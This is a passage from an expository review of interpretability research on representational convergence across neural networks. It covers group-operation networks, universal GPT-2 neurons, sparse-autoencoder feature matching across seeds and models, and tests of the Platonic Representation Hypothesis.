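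But networks trained from different seeds could differ in which matrix representations they learned and how many. Over 50 seeds for five cards, most networks learned two, usually the same two, but others learned more or different ones. None learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks share a general method but not the features they use to carry it out.

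He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved part of this for an idealised two-layer network. For any finite group, each hidden unit ends up using a single irreducible matrix representation (together with its complex conjugate). If the order of combination doesn't matter, as when adding hours on a clock, the unit ends up using whichever representation happens to be dominant at the start, and each is equally likely to be dominant. Training in this setting therefore always produces the same kind of feature, though chance determines which ones a given network has.

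### The same networks, read differently

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their view, the networks instead check which sets of shuffles the answer belongs to.

For example, a network might check whether two shuffles in a row take the card in place 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle takes it to place 3, the second has to take whatever is in place 3 to place 1. A hidden unit can test this by adding two numbers, one that depends on where the first shuffle sends the card and one that depends on which place the second shuffle takes to place 1. Each number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, assigned so that the two sum to zero exactly when the places match. A unit that outputs zero for negative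 sums misses half of the mismatches, but another unit with the signs reversed can detect the rest.

The shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. We can get all of them by taking each shuffle that leaves the card in place 5 where it is and combining it with the same further shuffle. For five cards, there are 25 questions of the form "Does this shuffle move the card in place i to place j?", and their answers together identify the shuffle.

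Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on shuffles of five or six cards. For more than 99% of the hidden units, knowing the coset of each input shuffle made the unit's incoming signal easier to predict, and usually determined it almost exactly. They also replaced the units' usual function with the absolute value, which keeps the size of a sum but drops its sign. On their account, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so this change should reduce the error. The average error did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

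In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) think both earlier accounts describe single units correctly but don't explain how the units work together. In their account, each matrix representation has a small set of vectors that its matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network uses a hidden unit for each ordered pair of vectors. This explains why networks for shuffles of five cards tend to use one four-dimensional matrix representation rather than another of the same dimension. The first needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 units, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 units.

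Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network in less time than it takes to try every input. A correct account should make this possible, because it shows which calculations we can skip. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on five cards, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which departed from the account in ways they could identify. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, although this may be partly because they had to turn an informal explanation into a precise one.

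Wu and colleagues also tried Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew didn't fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as before. Such interventions can refute an account, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

### How abstract an algorithm is

The same kind of dispute arose over addition on a clock face. Researchers had described two methods. The "Clock" method adds the two angles, as in the example above. The "Pizza" method finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle and doubles its angle. For nine and five, the midpoint lies at 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, which is again 60°. But the methods differ, because if the two hours are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no direction.

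McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Each unit responds to answers that lie close together on its own circle. With 30° per hour, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3, while with 150° per hour they are 7 and 9. If some units narrow the answer to 1, 2 or 3, and others narrow it to 7, 2 or 9, the answer must be 2. They found this pattern in networks of two designs with one to four layers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the designs associated with Clock and Pizza also have equivalent geometries when we study all the units for one rotation together.

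Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which we call the same algorithm even when programs implement it with different data structures. The more detail we ignore, the more networks match, just as ignoring a larger group of transformations makes more representations equivalent. McCracken and colleagues' account is still informative because it rules out alternatives, such as memorising every sum. It also predicts that networks with several layers, or with learned input vectors, need only a few rotations, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the number of hours.

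The clock also shows that networks can use the same method but have different geometries. Suppose one network uses only the 30° rotation and another only the 150° one. Both place the twelve hours evenly around a circle, but in different orders. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.32, although both networks add the hours correctly and in the same way. A blind search would find a perfect match between the two circles, but it could pair 1 with 5 and 2 with 10. These networks would have different concepts of two o'clock on Churchland's theory, but they might well have the same concept if content depends on use.

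### Language models that agree before they answer

Nobody can yet work out the whole algorithm of a large language model, so researchers look for indirect signs that models use their representations in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. They used 14 models for the main results and two larger ones as a check. For each problem, they recorded every model's states at the last token of the question, then used CKA to compare these states between models.

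Usama and Chang conclude that the models represent a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. One of their reasons is that the models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models failed. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they did not test this independently.

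A second reason comes from comparing layers. The researchers trained probes to predict from a model's state whether its answer would be correct, and divided each model at the first layer where the probes did better than chance. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with such a sharp fall.

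Lastly, they tested whether the models use the information the probes found. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's successes with 66% accuracy. When they removed the corresponding directions from a model's activations, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. They infer that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found very little shared information. A probe might also succeed just by detecting that a question looks hard, and there is no reason removing that information should change the answer.

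These results are about states from before a model has written anything, so they don't compare the models' reasoning step by step. They do show that two models can have a high CKA and still give very different answers. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on questions they answered the same way (0.906).

### What the untrained models show

Usama and Chang's most striking result is a control. They repeated the comparison with untrained models, which had random weights, and got an average CKA of 0.864. The trained models scored only 0.612. (This is well below the 0.83 to 0.90 of the main analysis, and they don't explain the difference.)

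Part of the high score may come from the measure, since even random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.79 with 800 problems and layers of 3,000 units. But the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Unrelated states would have an overlap close to zero, so the untrained models must have had something real in common. They all processed the same questions, and random weights can preserve many of the similarities between inputs, such as shared words or similar length.

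The control shows that a CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 isn't evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Researchers need to compare such scores with those of untrained models.

Usama and Chang draw a stronger conclusion, that training makes models less similar and that the remaining similarity comes mostly from their shared design and data. This doesn't follow from the two averages. Training might have destroyed most of the similarity that comes from the wording of the questions and replaced it with a smaller amount based on their meaning. Total similarity would then fall even though all the remaining similarity was learned. We could distinguish these possibilities by comparing each trained model with its own untrained version, or by using questions that share a meaning but few words. Until someone does this, the control is a reason not to infer shared knowledge from a raw similarity score,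 but it isn't evidence that the models share no knowledge.

### The same picture from different parts

Identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar use either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each produce a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. The finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so we can check that two networks behave identically, which is impossible for a language model. Each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, which shows what the unit contributes.

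One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which pictures evolved through a search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues used the usual method, reducing error in small steps, to train another network to reproduce the skull. The evolved network's hidden units built the picture from fairly orderly parts, while the trained network's hidden units split up what should have been single parts and mixed them with others. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at changing one aspect of the picture while keeping its overall structure.

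This extends Churchland's remark that two systems with nearly the same partitions can still learn differently from new experience. Here the networks behave identically, and the difference appears only when they change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that draws one picture is a very limited model of a large network, so we don't know how often large models with similar behaviour differ in this way.

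### Agreement at different levels

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of agreement in use than for others. Separately trained networks often divide their inputs into classes in a form that another network can use after a simple translation, but this agreement is weak, because clusters of noise can have it too. Some evidence supports a stronger kind within families of language models, where a direction can keep its effect on behaviour after researchers move it from one model to another. Good evidence suggests that the group networks share a general method, but their particular features vary with the random seed, and even the best-tested account covers only about half of the networks. For reasoning in large language models, similarity scores provide very little evidence about whether the models use their representations in the same way.

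Fodor and Lepore argue that states belong to the same kind only when they do the same thing, but whether two states do the same thing depends on how precisely we describe what they do. Two clock networks with different rotations both use their state for nine o'clock to add nine hours, so the two states do the same thing at that level of description. But they have different effects on individual units, as do the corresponding states of almost any two networks that learned separately.

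## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that recur across models

Two layers can get a high overall similarity score even when particular concepts do not match, so interpretability researchers also compare models one neuron or feature at a time. For instance, they check whether a feature that responds to the names of months in one model has a counterpart in another. Such a match can hold even if the rest of the two geometries differ, so it is the kind of evidence an atomist would look for.

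### The universality claim

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they presented as speculative. The first is that features, understood as directions in activation space, are the right units of analysis. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a computation. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain why universality matters in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If it is true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it when studying a new model. It makes little sense to spend months working out the details of one model's circuits if every model has its own.

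In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks and found that the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces (flat regions, such as a plane inside a larger space) but not the same individual directions within them. Later studies, mostly of image networks, gave conflicting results, although some detectors, such as those for curves at a particular angle, appeared repeatedly. Networks that learned to combine members of a mathematical group shared a general method but not always the same features.

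### Single neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons, the units of a language model, recur across models. They compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seeds. These conditions favoured finding shared neurons, since models that differ in more ways would presumably have fewer in common.

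For each neuron i in one copy, they calculated the correlation ρ between its activation and that of every neuron j in another copy, over 100 million tokens (words and fragments of words), and kept the highest. The larger version of GPT-2 that they studied has 98,304 neurons, so some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. To correct for this, they also mixed the neurons of each layer at random, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's activation space, and found the highest correlation with any of the mixtures. The excess correlation is the average difference over the other copies:

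$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here M is the set of other copies, and the bar marks correlations with the mixtures. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with its best counterpart and 0.2 with the best mixture, the excess is 0.6. Since a rotation leaves the geometry unchanged, a high excess shows that a particular unit has a counterpart.

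Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 neurons in the larger GPT-2, or about 1.3%, met it. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2.

The few universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. They are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single thing. Many respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 English letters, some universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, a token's position in the text, medical writing, or places in Canada.

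Some of these neurons in the later layers raise the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, usually a year, and others lower the probability of an opening bracket. In all five copies, neurons that raise the probability of some group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower it outnumber them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that seems to control the model's confidence. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model spread its probability over more tokens, but the correct token's rank hardly changed.

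*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80% of them were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. This suggests that they matter, but Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which alone could make removing them more damaging than removing typical neurons.

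Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. Their result doesn't refute universality for features, because two networks can represent the same property along directions that don't match any single neuron, as one of the toy networks did with "animal".

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has units, and so spreads each property over many of them. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, tries to undo this with its long list of directions, often called a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

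$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the model's activation pattern h into a list z of feature activations, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation and adds the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the loss

$$L = |h-\hat h|^2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

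The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, for instance by adding up their activations. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k most active features.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with no bias, and k is 1. For the activation pattern (1.2, 1.6), the three features score 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. The autoencoder keeps only the third, which scores highest, and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the pattern exactly, so one feature accounts for the activity of both units. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 directions, with 64 features active at a time.

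Researchers usually call each dictionary entry a feature, but someone still has to work out what it represents, normally by looking at the texts that activate it most.

### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Like hidden units, a sparse autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so researchers have to match the features of one autoencoder to those of another. If both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare the features' directions by cosine similarity. Directions from different models lie in different spaces, so researchers have to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations.

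Either way we get a table of scores. The following correlations between three features of model A and three of model B are invented.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If we pair each feature of A with its best partner in B, A1 and A2 both go with B1, and A3 goes with B3. With a threshold of 0.7, two of A's three features have a match, but it is the same one. If we instead accept the strongest pair first and allow each feature only one partner, A1 is paired with B1, A2 is left with B2 at 0.30, and only one match passes. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85 instead of 1.40. Two matches then pass, but A1 is no longer paired with its closest counterpart. All three methods give A3 a partner, so without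 a threshold every feature would seem to have a match.

The choice between matching each feature to its best partner and pairing features one-to-one can make little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both methods gave nearly the same set of matched features for autoencoders trained on one model.

### Partial matches between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired features by correlated activations and removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. They also required paired features to share at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs.

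They then tested whether the surviving features had similar relations to one another in both models by comparing the features' directions, which they had not used to make the pairs. Between the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. Groups of features with related meanings also matched. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. Features about countries matched well in Pythia, but not significantly better than chance between a Gemma 1 and a Gemma 2 model.

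The distances among features were much less alike. The two Gemma 2 models had an RSA score of only 0.195, although random pairs scored close to zero. SVCCA ignores most stretching, but content depends on distances in Churchland's theory, so the RSA score is more relevant to the theory. All these scores describe only the features that remained after filtering, not the other 80%.

Those features may have gone unmatched because the models really differ, or because the autoencoders failed to find the counterparts. One result from Lan and colleagues suggests that the autoencoders matter a lot. When they used their own autoencoders for Pythia, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of the pairs remained. With published ones trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% remained.

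### One model, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a single model, Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the two autoencoders' features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

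Only 42% of the 32,768 features passed, and only 30% did in a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

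Older autoencoders, which penalise the sum of activations, agree more across random seeds than TopK autoencoders do, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that they also reconstruct less of their input. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, the older design explained 83% of the variance and had almost no unstable features, while TopK explained 89% and about 10% of its features were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 from different seeds and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half the features were stable, and the average feature reappeared in 75% of runs. This is more agreement between seeds than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues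 compared only decoder directions.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features because they are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, such as capital letters or a particular string of letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

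Taken together, however, the unstable features occupy a similar subspace in every run, so they are not just noise. For example, suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where they knew the true features. Twenty features that all lay in one plane were hard to recover individually, but the autoencoders found roughly the right plane. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

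This resembles what Li and colleagues found for units in 2015. It also means that two models could represent the same small family of properties while their autoencoders divide that family into different features. We could detect the similarity by comparing subspaces, but we could no longer match individual properties between the models.

### What more data can fix

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

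Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare autoencoders trained on less data with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK-style design on Gemma 2, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that two autoencoders have found the same features.

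Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders. Each autoencoder has thousands of features, so this would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the amount of data grows. They assume that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features achieves it. If several sets of directions within a subspace do equally well, the second assumption fails, and more data won't determine which set an autoencoder learns.

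Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and inputs combine these directions in enough different ways, then no other list is as efficient. A shorter list, for example, would need at least twice as many active directions for some inputs. Similarly, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a clumsy combination of words to describe a tree on its own.

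Their theory also predicts that small dictionaries contain the most common features, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

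These results fit with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones. If autoencoders find common features more reliably than rare ones, a missing match between models is stronger evidence of a real difference when the feature is common. But Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries within one model at a time, so their results show that a model can have stable features, not that two models share them.

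### One dictionary for several models

Another solution is to train a single dictionary on several models at once, so nobody has to pair features afterwards. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several sets of activations. Researchers mostly use them to find what has changed between a model and a further-trained version of it. Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues first built universal sparse autoencoders for image models. For each batch of inputs, these encode the activations of one randomly chosen model and use the result to reconstruct the activations of every model.

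In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 features on four small language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The models divide text into tokens differently, so an algorithm first finds stretches where all four have covered the same text. If one model has a single token for "1989" and another has "198" and "9", the stretch does not end until both have covered the whole number.

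At each of these points, every encoder scores all the features. The method rescales each model's scores to the same overall size and adds them up, and the 128 features with the highest totals become active for all four models. Half the time during training, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each decoder has to reconstruct its model's activations from that model's scores, and also from those of the other three.

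On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the four models' activations, while separate autoencoders for each model explained 83.1%. Ognev and colleagues also measured how well a feature's activations correlated between models when features were selected separately for each model.

| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders, features paired afterwards | 83% | 0.43 |
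| SharedSAE | 80% | 0.79 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 76% | 0.00 |
| SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary | 61% | 0.00 |

(The correlations for the last two methods come from shorter training runs than the other figures.)

Each model selected its active features separately, which matters because features will correlate almost automatically if all models must activate the same ones. Suppose a feature is active for two of ten tokens, with values 1 and 2 in one model and 2 and 1 in the other. The correlation over those two tokens is −1, but over all ten it is 0.76 because the eight zeros coincide. With joint selection, SPARC had a median correlation of 0.94, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90, but SPARC's median fell to zero when the models selected separately.

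The median of zero is also misleading, because it understates how much the models agreed. For any one token, SPARC's four models still agreed on 49 of 128 features when each selected features alone, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used only a quarter of the dictionary, and the other three models disagreed about many rarely used features, which dominate the median.

### Separating the autoencoder from the models

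Failure to match features across models could result from the autoencoders rather than the models, and success with a joint dictionary could result from how it was trained. The most useful control for the first problem is to match features between two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds. Their agreement shows how much agreement we could expect between two models with exactly the same features.

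Suppose, for simplicity, that an autoencoder finds any given feature with probability q, and that two models share a fraction s of their features. Two autoencoders trained on the same model will then agree on a fraction q of their features, and autoencoders trained on different models will agree on a fraction sq. If these figures are 42% and 21%, the models share half their features rather than a fifth. This assumes that shared features are no easier to find than the rest. They probably are easier, so the estimate is probably too high.

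Ognev and colleagues ran this control, along with several others.

| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Features shuffled among others that are active about as often | about 0 |
| Raw units of different models, best partner | 0.14 |
| Separate autoencoders on different models, best partner | 0.45 |
| Separate autoencoders on one model, different seeds, best partner | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |

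Disagreement between the autoencoders therefore explains part of the poor matching between models, but not all of it, since 0.45 is well below 0.77. The rest could come from real differences between the models. The size of the gap is uncertain because this is based on a single pair of seeds for one model.

SharedSAE's correlation is higher than two autoencoders achieve on a single model, which is possible only because its encoders were trained together. This training produces some of the agreement. In an earlier version, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each model's scores reconstruct the other models' activations. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, but each model's own reconstruction hardly changed, so the dictionary could describe the models about equally well with less agreement between them.

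To test whether the agreement extends beyond models trained together, they trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's features correlated with those of the others as well as when all four were trained together, and the reconstruction was 98% as good as a separate autoencoder's. Training still pushes the features to agree, because the new encoder learns partly from the features that the other three models select. The result shows that the fourth model contains the information needed to compute the same features, much as a successful stitch shows that a layer separates the right classes.

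Researchers can use synthetic data to test whether a joint dictionary finds real features. Ognev and colleagues planted the same 512 known concepts in three synthetic models, and the joint dictionary recovered them as well as separate autoencoders did. A harder test would plant some concepts in all the models and others in only one, then count how many of the single-model concepts appear in the dictionary as common to all.

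Untrained models are another control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability depends on something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions of the features did not reliably distinguish the trained model from the random one, because they could still score well for the random model. Attaching an untrained model to a frozen shared dictionary would show how much agreement comes from the text alone. Features for single words, such as the SharedSAE feature that responds to "free" in all four models, would be most likely to remain, since random weights can preserve shared wording.

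None of these controls tests whether the models use a feature in the same way. When Ognev and colleagues scored how features affect each model's output, the average correlation between models was only 0.48. Strengthening the same feature pushed all four models towards the same concept, but strengthening features that detect particular tokens had no such effect in any of them.

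## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its tests

Most of the studies of neurons and features compared language models with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Here, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the events they depict or describe are the objects. As models improve, one trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should therefore come to represent the world in the same way. Churchland would presumably welcome this, since he wanted creatures with different senses to be able to share concepts.

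### Pictures and their captions

To test this, Huh and colleagues gave a vision model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave a language model their captions. They then measured the nearest-neighbour overlap, comparing each picture's 10 nearest pictures in the vision model's space with its caption's 10 nearest captions in the language model's space. They didn't know which layers to compare, so they tried every pair and kept the highest score.

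Overlap between the language and vision models rose with the language model's skill at predicting text and with the quality of the vision model. But the highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched.

Some matches would occur by chance. Each picture has 1,023 possible neighbours, so if the two spaces were unrelated, the caption of each of its 10 nearest pictures would have a 10/1,023 chance of being among the 10 nearest captions. The expected overlap is therefore about 0.0098, and 0.16 is about 16 times that. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

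They also compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of a standard set of 19 tasks were more similar to one another.

### Being alike and growing more alike

The hypothesis claims both that capable models represent things alike and that models grow more alike as they become more capable. These claims need different evidence. If the overlap in neighbours rises from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15 over three increasingly capable models, the trend fits the second claim, but 85% of the neighbours still differ at the highest overlap. If the overlap is 0.9 for all three, the models are very alike but show no sign of converging.

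The captions are better evidence for the trend than for the likeness. Even the trend is hard to interpret, because it comes from comparing different models, and the more capable ones usually also have more and wider layers and more training data. Likeness is hard to interpret because models can be alike without having learned anything. Usama and Chang's untrained models had higher similarity scores than their trained ones.

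Under state-space semantics, Churchland can say that Joan and John share concepts if their geometries are similar enough, whether or not people's geometries are becoming more similar.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest that learning many tasks, greater capacity and a bias towards simple solutions all push models towards the same representation. A network that only has to tell mines from rocks can arrange its states in many ways, but fewer of those arrangements would also let it estimate an object's size, depth and age. A model that learns many tasks therefore has fewer possible representations. If one representation is best, larger models are more likely to find it. And if networks are biased towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly, large models are less likely to reach solutions unlike those of other models.

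These reasons are plausible, but the experiment with captions doesn't test them separately. The appeals to capacity and simplicity also assume there are few equally good solutions. The clock networks show how this assumption can fail, because rotating by 30° per hour and by 150° per hour work equally well and are equally simple.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, under mild conditions, the inner product of such a model's states for two observations a and b approaches

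$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and c is the same for all pairs. Suppose cats and dogs each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.02. That is twice as often as they would by chance, so the logarithm is 0.69. If cats and trucks occur together half as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is −0.69. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence, then the probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences. Picture models and sentence models then end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant, and the same distances.

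Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and abstract beliefs are hard to draw. They propose that the information the two kinds of data share limits how alike the models can become, and found that more detailed captions raise the overlap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the hypothesis doesn't specify which representation the models are converging on, since a probability distribution over events is not a representation.

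A test with colours fits the idealized argument better. Huh and colleagues counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs and used the counts to place colours in a space. They also measured the distances between 20 colour words in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours. This test improves on Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks in one respect, because these models did not learn from colour labels.

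### Two ways to inflate a score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than smaller ones even if they have no more in common.

One is the width of the layers. As we saw, the CKA between two tables of random numbers is near p/(p + n) for p units and n inputs. The models in the caption experiment had between 0.19 and 8 units per input, and over that range the CKA for random numbers would rise from about 0.16 to 0.89. Real layers vary along far fewer directions than they have units, so their chance levels are lower but can still rise with width. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

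The other reason is that the search takes the highest score across all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. This favours deeper models, though the effect grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

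Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring what the whole procedure would give if the pairing of pictures and captions meant nothing:

1. Calculate the score for the true pairs, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and repeat the whole calculation. Every layer gets the same shuffle.
3. Do this many times (200 in their tests with artificial data), and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
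4. Rescale the true score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

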